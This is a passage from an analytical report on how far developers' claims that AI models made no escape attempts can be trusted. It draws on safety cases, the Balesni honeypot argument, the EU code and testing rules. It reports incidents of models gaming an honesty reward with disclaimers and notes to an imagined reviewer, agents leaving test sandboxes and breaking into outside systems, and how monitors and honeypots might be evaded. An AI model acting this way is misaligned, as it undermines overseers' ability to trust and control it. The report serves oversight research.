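Some of Anthropic's disclosures also make its evidence look weaker. In August, the company revealed that it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs, as Google had in its small run. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, and it is a reason to be more careful with any claim based on what Claude writes. Anthropic also described undoing three days of Mythos Preview's training in February, after the model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer and piling on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

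In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing failures it didn't have to reveal, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Such admissions are more credible than reassurances because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them, but they don't show how many other failures it has withheld or never found.

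Judging developers by the number of incidents they report is also risky. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes four incidents can look worse than one that reports none because it never searched. If customers and regulators judge developers this way, developers will have less reason to search.

### When outside testers fail

Tests that outside organisations build or run can also be unsafe. Irregular built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's incidents began, and AISI's incident happened in a test that AISI ran. Anthropic concedes that its efforts to improve security had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". When two organisations share responsibility for a test, each may assume that the other has checked the connection. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to follow a set of rules before they run its unreleased models with reduced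 safeguards.

Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. But each evaluator that holds a company's transcripts adds to the risk of a leak, which gives developers a legitimate reason to limit access.

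In the same update, METR wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The statement is suitably cautious, and METR promised more detail. But it covers only hacking of third parties, not every attempt to leave the sandbox, and METR didn't say how many runs it had scanned or how many real cases the scan would have caught. Without those figures, the statement is no stronger as evidence than the same statement from a developer.

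## What written standards require of such a claim

Companies, governments and researchers have begun to write standards for arguing that an AI system is safe and for running dangerous tests. Most of these standards were not written for reports about escape attempts, but a reader can still use them to judge such a report by criteria other than the developer's own.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It breaks a top claim into smaller claims that, if all true, would make the top claim true. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence.

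Suppose the nature charity gives the bird table to a new agent, and the technician wants to show that this one never opened staff files. That top claim might rest on three others: the shared drive is the only way to reach the files, the drive logs every visit, and the log contains no visit by the agent. The evidence would be a plan of the network, a trial visit that appeared in the log, and the log itself. If a colleague then remembers an old backup that also holds the files, the first supporting claim is false, and the top claim is no longer supported even if the log is accurate.

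Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and three co-authors, sorted the arguments an AI developer could make into four categories. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. A report of no escape attempts mainly supports an argument from trustworthiness. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed four components of a safety case, which are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the setting in which the case holds).

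OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases after its models broke into Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for these practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. A model must now pass a safety review before staff can use it outside the isolated research setting, and another before release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

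Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for advanced AI is still young. Safety cases are hard to apply to AI partly because engineers developed the method for predictable systems built to a specification, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that AI systems are fundamentally different. No design lists what a language model will do, so an engineer can't check the model against its design as they would a valve. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

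### One published argument, premise by premise

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, by Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, contains an argument that fits a claim of no escape attempts fairly well. Scheming, in their sense, means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They write the risk as a product of three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it does)

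A report of no escape attempts is mostly evidence about the middle term. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind that term was too immature to be the main basis for a safety case, so they used it only to support arguments about the other two.

Their worked example is hypothetical. An AI company wants an agent to prepare training data, and researchers first put it through 1,000 honeypots that seem to offer chances to acquire resources or disable oversight. The argument that the agent is unlikely to misbehave in real use goes roughly as follows:

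- If the agent were misaligned, the honeypots would probably draw out either misbehaviour or reasoning about faking good behaviour, because they are diverse and offer clearly better opportunities than real work.
- Automated monitors and human reviewers would catch all the misbehaviour, and probes of the model's internal activity would catch all the reasoning about faking.
- The agent's alignment would stay the same throughout its use.
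- The tests put the rate of such behaviour at 0.1% or less.

We can apply this to escape by replacing "misbehaviour" with "escape attempts". The fit is imperfect because an agent with no covert goal may leave its sandbox just to finish a job. We can still compare the argument with five premises a reader would want a developer to establish.

**The developer defined the boundary and an attempt.** The argument does not cover this. A safety case of this kind begins by specifying unacceptable outcomes, and the worked example names a particular attack on the training data, but this defines only the harm to be avoided. The honeypot results count "safe and honest actions" without a definition of where safe actions end. A developer could therefore follow the whole argument for the bird-counting agent and report either no attempts or several, depending on how it defined an attempt.

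**Escape was within reach.** The argument covers this requirement with the premise that honeypots offer better apparent opportunities than real work, but Balesni and colleagues do not say how to measure "better". Elsewhere in the example, they simulate the agent's intended job and tell it to carry out the attack. It succeeds about half the time, so they reject the argument that the agent is incapable of harm. For an escape claim, the same kind of test would show that the model could have got out, but not that it noticed the opportunity.

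**The records were complete.** The argument assumes, without stating it as a premise, that everything the agent did is available to the monitors and reviewers. This gap is small for an imagined set of 1,000 tests run by one team, but a real archive can be much messier, as Anthropic found when its first search missed a set of transcripts.

**The search had known recall.** The honeypot argument assumes that reviewers catch everything, which amounts to a recall of 100%. Balesni and colleagues treat recall more carefully in a separate argument about control measures, where a "red team" prompts and trains the agent to act out attacks. After two earlier versions of the monitoring have failed, the automated monitor misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags. The combined miss rate is:

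0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495

The recall is therefore about 98.5%. The agent fails at half of the attacks that get through, so the chance of a successful undetected attack is about 0.75%, which a judge in the example accepts. The numbers are invented, but they show that the researchers would count a measured miss rate against deliberate attacks as support. The researchers add that the red team must be at least as good as the model at evading the controls, and must want to find flaws. Choosing people who hold no stock in the company is one way to encourage that.

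A developer could measure the recall of a search for escape attempts in much the same way. The developer would still have to argue that the red team's staged attempts resemble real ones, including brief or half-hearted ones.

**Being tested was not the only reason the model behaved well.** The paper develops this premise most. In the paper, chain-of-thought monitoring counts as support if the model cannot disguise its scheming or scheme without writing anything down. If it can do either, developers would need probes of its internal activity, which they should first validate on models that do scheme. In the example, the probes fire on 0.5% of inputs. The researchers find that the honeypots' wording triggered them, so they rewrite the honeypots and rerun the tests.

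Showing that the model can't recognise a honeypot also helps, but Balesni and colleagues consider it insufficient. A model might believe an opportunity is real and still judge it too risky. It might also misbehave only rarely. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 opportunities would make no attempt in 1,000 honeypots about 90% of the time.

By 2026 this premise had become harder to satisfy. GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, and Anthropic considered its readings of Mythos 5's internal activity inconclusive. Balesni and colleagues had warned in 2024 that nobody had yet met the assumptions behind the honeypot argument. Even if someone did, they expected the argument to provide only "moderately strong evidence" against consistent scheming.

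To show that a model made no escape attempt in a given set of tests, a developer needs a definition of an attempt, complete records, and a search that misses few attempts. Anyone using the clean record to predict what the model will do elsewhere also needs to know whether the model could have escaped and whether it knew it was being tested. The honeypot argument covers that prediction much more thoroughly than it covers whether the record was clean.

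The example's agent acts safely in 99.9% of the 1,000 honeypots, so it presumably acts unsafely in one, which the example doesn't explain. For a report of no escape attempts, that case would matter more than the other 999. The argument then puts the rate of unsafe behavior at 0.1% or less, but 0.1% is only the observed rate. A true rate of about 0.47% would still produce at most one failure in 1,000 independent tests 5% of the time.

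### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists loss of control among the risks that every signatory must assess, so it covers evidence about whether a model tried to escape.

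The chapter sets four main requirements for model evaluations:

- **Validity.** The results must be sound in the setting where the developer measured them, and must be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.
- **Reproducibility.** Others must be able to get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.
- **Adequate elicitation.** Testers must make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, and must reduce the risk that it deceives them, for example by sandbagging.
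- **Independent evaluators.** Qualified outsiders must test the model as well as the developer, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

A developer that followed these requirements closely would have to address many of the weaknesses in a bare report of no attempts. The result would be unreliable even within the test if the grader missed half the attempts, and it would be a poorer guide to real use if the model recognised the test. But the code leaves developers considerable freedom in how they show validity. They send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so a customer may not be able to tell how well a developer has supported a particular claim.

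Under the Act as adopted, the duties on developers of new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

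Internal tests may also fall partly outside a developer's compliance work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might get around oversight. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that 日本時事新聞 says OpenAI never planned to release. Whether the framework covers tests of such a model would depend on how broadly OpenAI reads "in some cases".

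### Rules for running dangerous tests

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published the rules it asks outside testers to follow in cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic also follows these rules itself.

By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

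Before the test, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when it isn't. Each prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, because a false statement of that kind had helped Claude dismiss signs that it was on the real internet. During the test, a monitor that has been given the scope reads the model's thinking, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

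These are sensible rules for preventing another incident, and they would also improve the evidence for a literal claim that the model made no attempts. A clear scope makes attempts easier to identify, and the network record gives graders evidence besides the model's own account.

The same rules make a record with no escape attempts less informative about what the model is inclined to do. If the model escapes in the trial, the tester will presumably close that route before the real test. In Siren, explicitly telling models where the boundaries were greatly reduced how often they reached outside them. Giving models solvable tasks also removes one of the main reasons to try. Developers therefore still need separate tests of the model's propensity to escape.

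日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Live monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The quick detection is encouraging, especially since OpenAI had taken two months to recognise what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach, but one success does not show what share of such incidents the monitor catches.

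Other organisations are working on similar rules. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announced a white paper on running cybersecurity tests securely, to which OpenAI expects to contribute. Australia's government has issued guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

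AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its July incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, so most of its testing could resume. Eleven days later, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out AISI's plans to develop shared practices with industry. The institute is not trying to impose requirements, but it hopes the practices will later inform formal standards.

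### Which rules bind, and how much evidence they demand

| Rule | Force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Valid and reproducible tests, adequate elicitation, outside evaluators |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law | A published safety framework and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
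| Anthropic's rules | Company policy, which outside testers agree to follow | Isolation, checks before a run, stated scope, live monitoring |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Company policy | A review of the model and its safeguards before each wider stage of use |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company goal, with a framework still in development | Evidence-based arguments about risk |
| AISI's best practice | Voluntary | Shared technical practices, still in development |

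The United States also has a voluntary federal framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

California's act comes closest to regulating the wording of a safety claim. It forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false report that a model did not try to escape might break that rule if the developer used it to argue that the risk of catastrophe was low. A mistaken sentence about what happened in one set of tests probably would not, particularly if the developer had reasonable grounds to believe it.

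The two laws, the EU code and Anthropic's rules set no threshold for evidence that a model did not try to escape. They don't specify a minimum number of clean runs, a required level of recall or a maximum acceptable rate of attempts. A verdict such as METR's, that Anthropic's risk report was far from adequate, therefore depends on the reviewer's judgement of how much evidence is enough.

If a regulator required only a set number of clean runs, such as 10,000, a developer could supply them from easy tasks in a sandbox with no visible way out, and the result would show little. A better rule might require developers to publish their definition of an escape attempt, the measured recall of their search for attempts, and the number of runs in which the model identified a possible way out. Customers could then decide how much evidence they needed. A bank giving an agent access to its accounts could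 reasonably demand more than a charity using one to count birds.

New legislation may provide some of what such a rule would need. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed two California bills on independent assessment, one on its infrastructure and one on standards for AI auditors. Auditors with agreed standards could at least apply the same test to every developer's claim.
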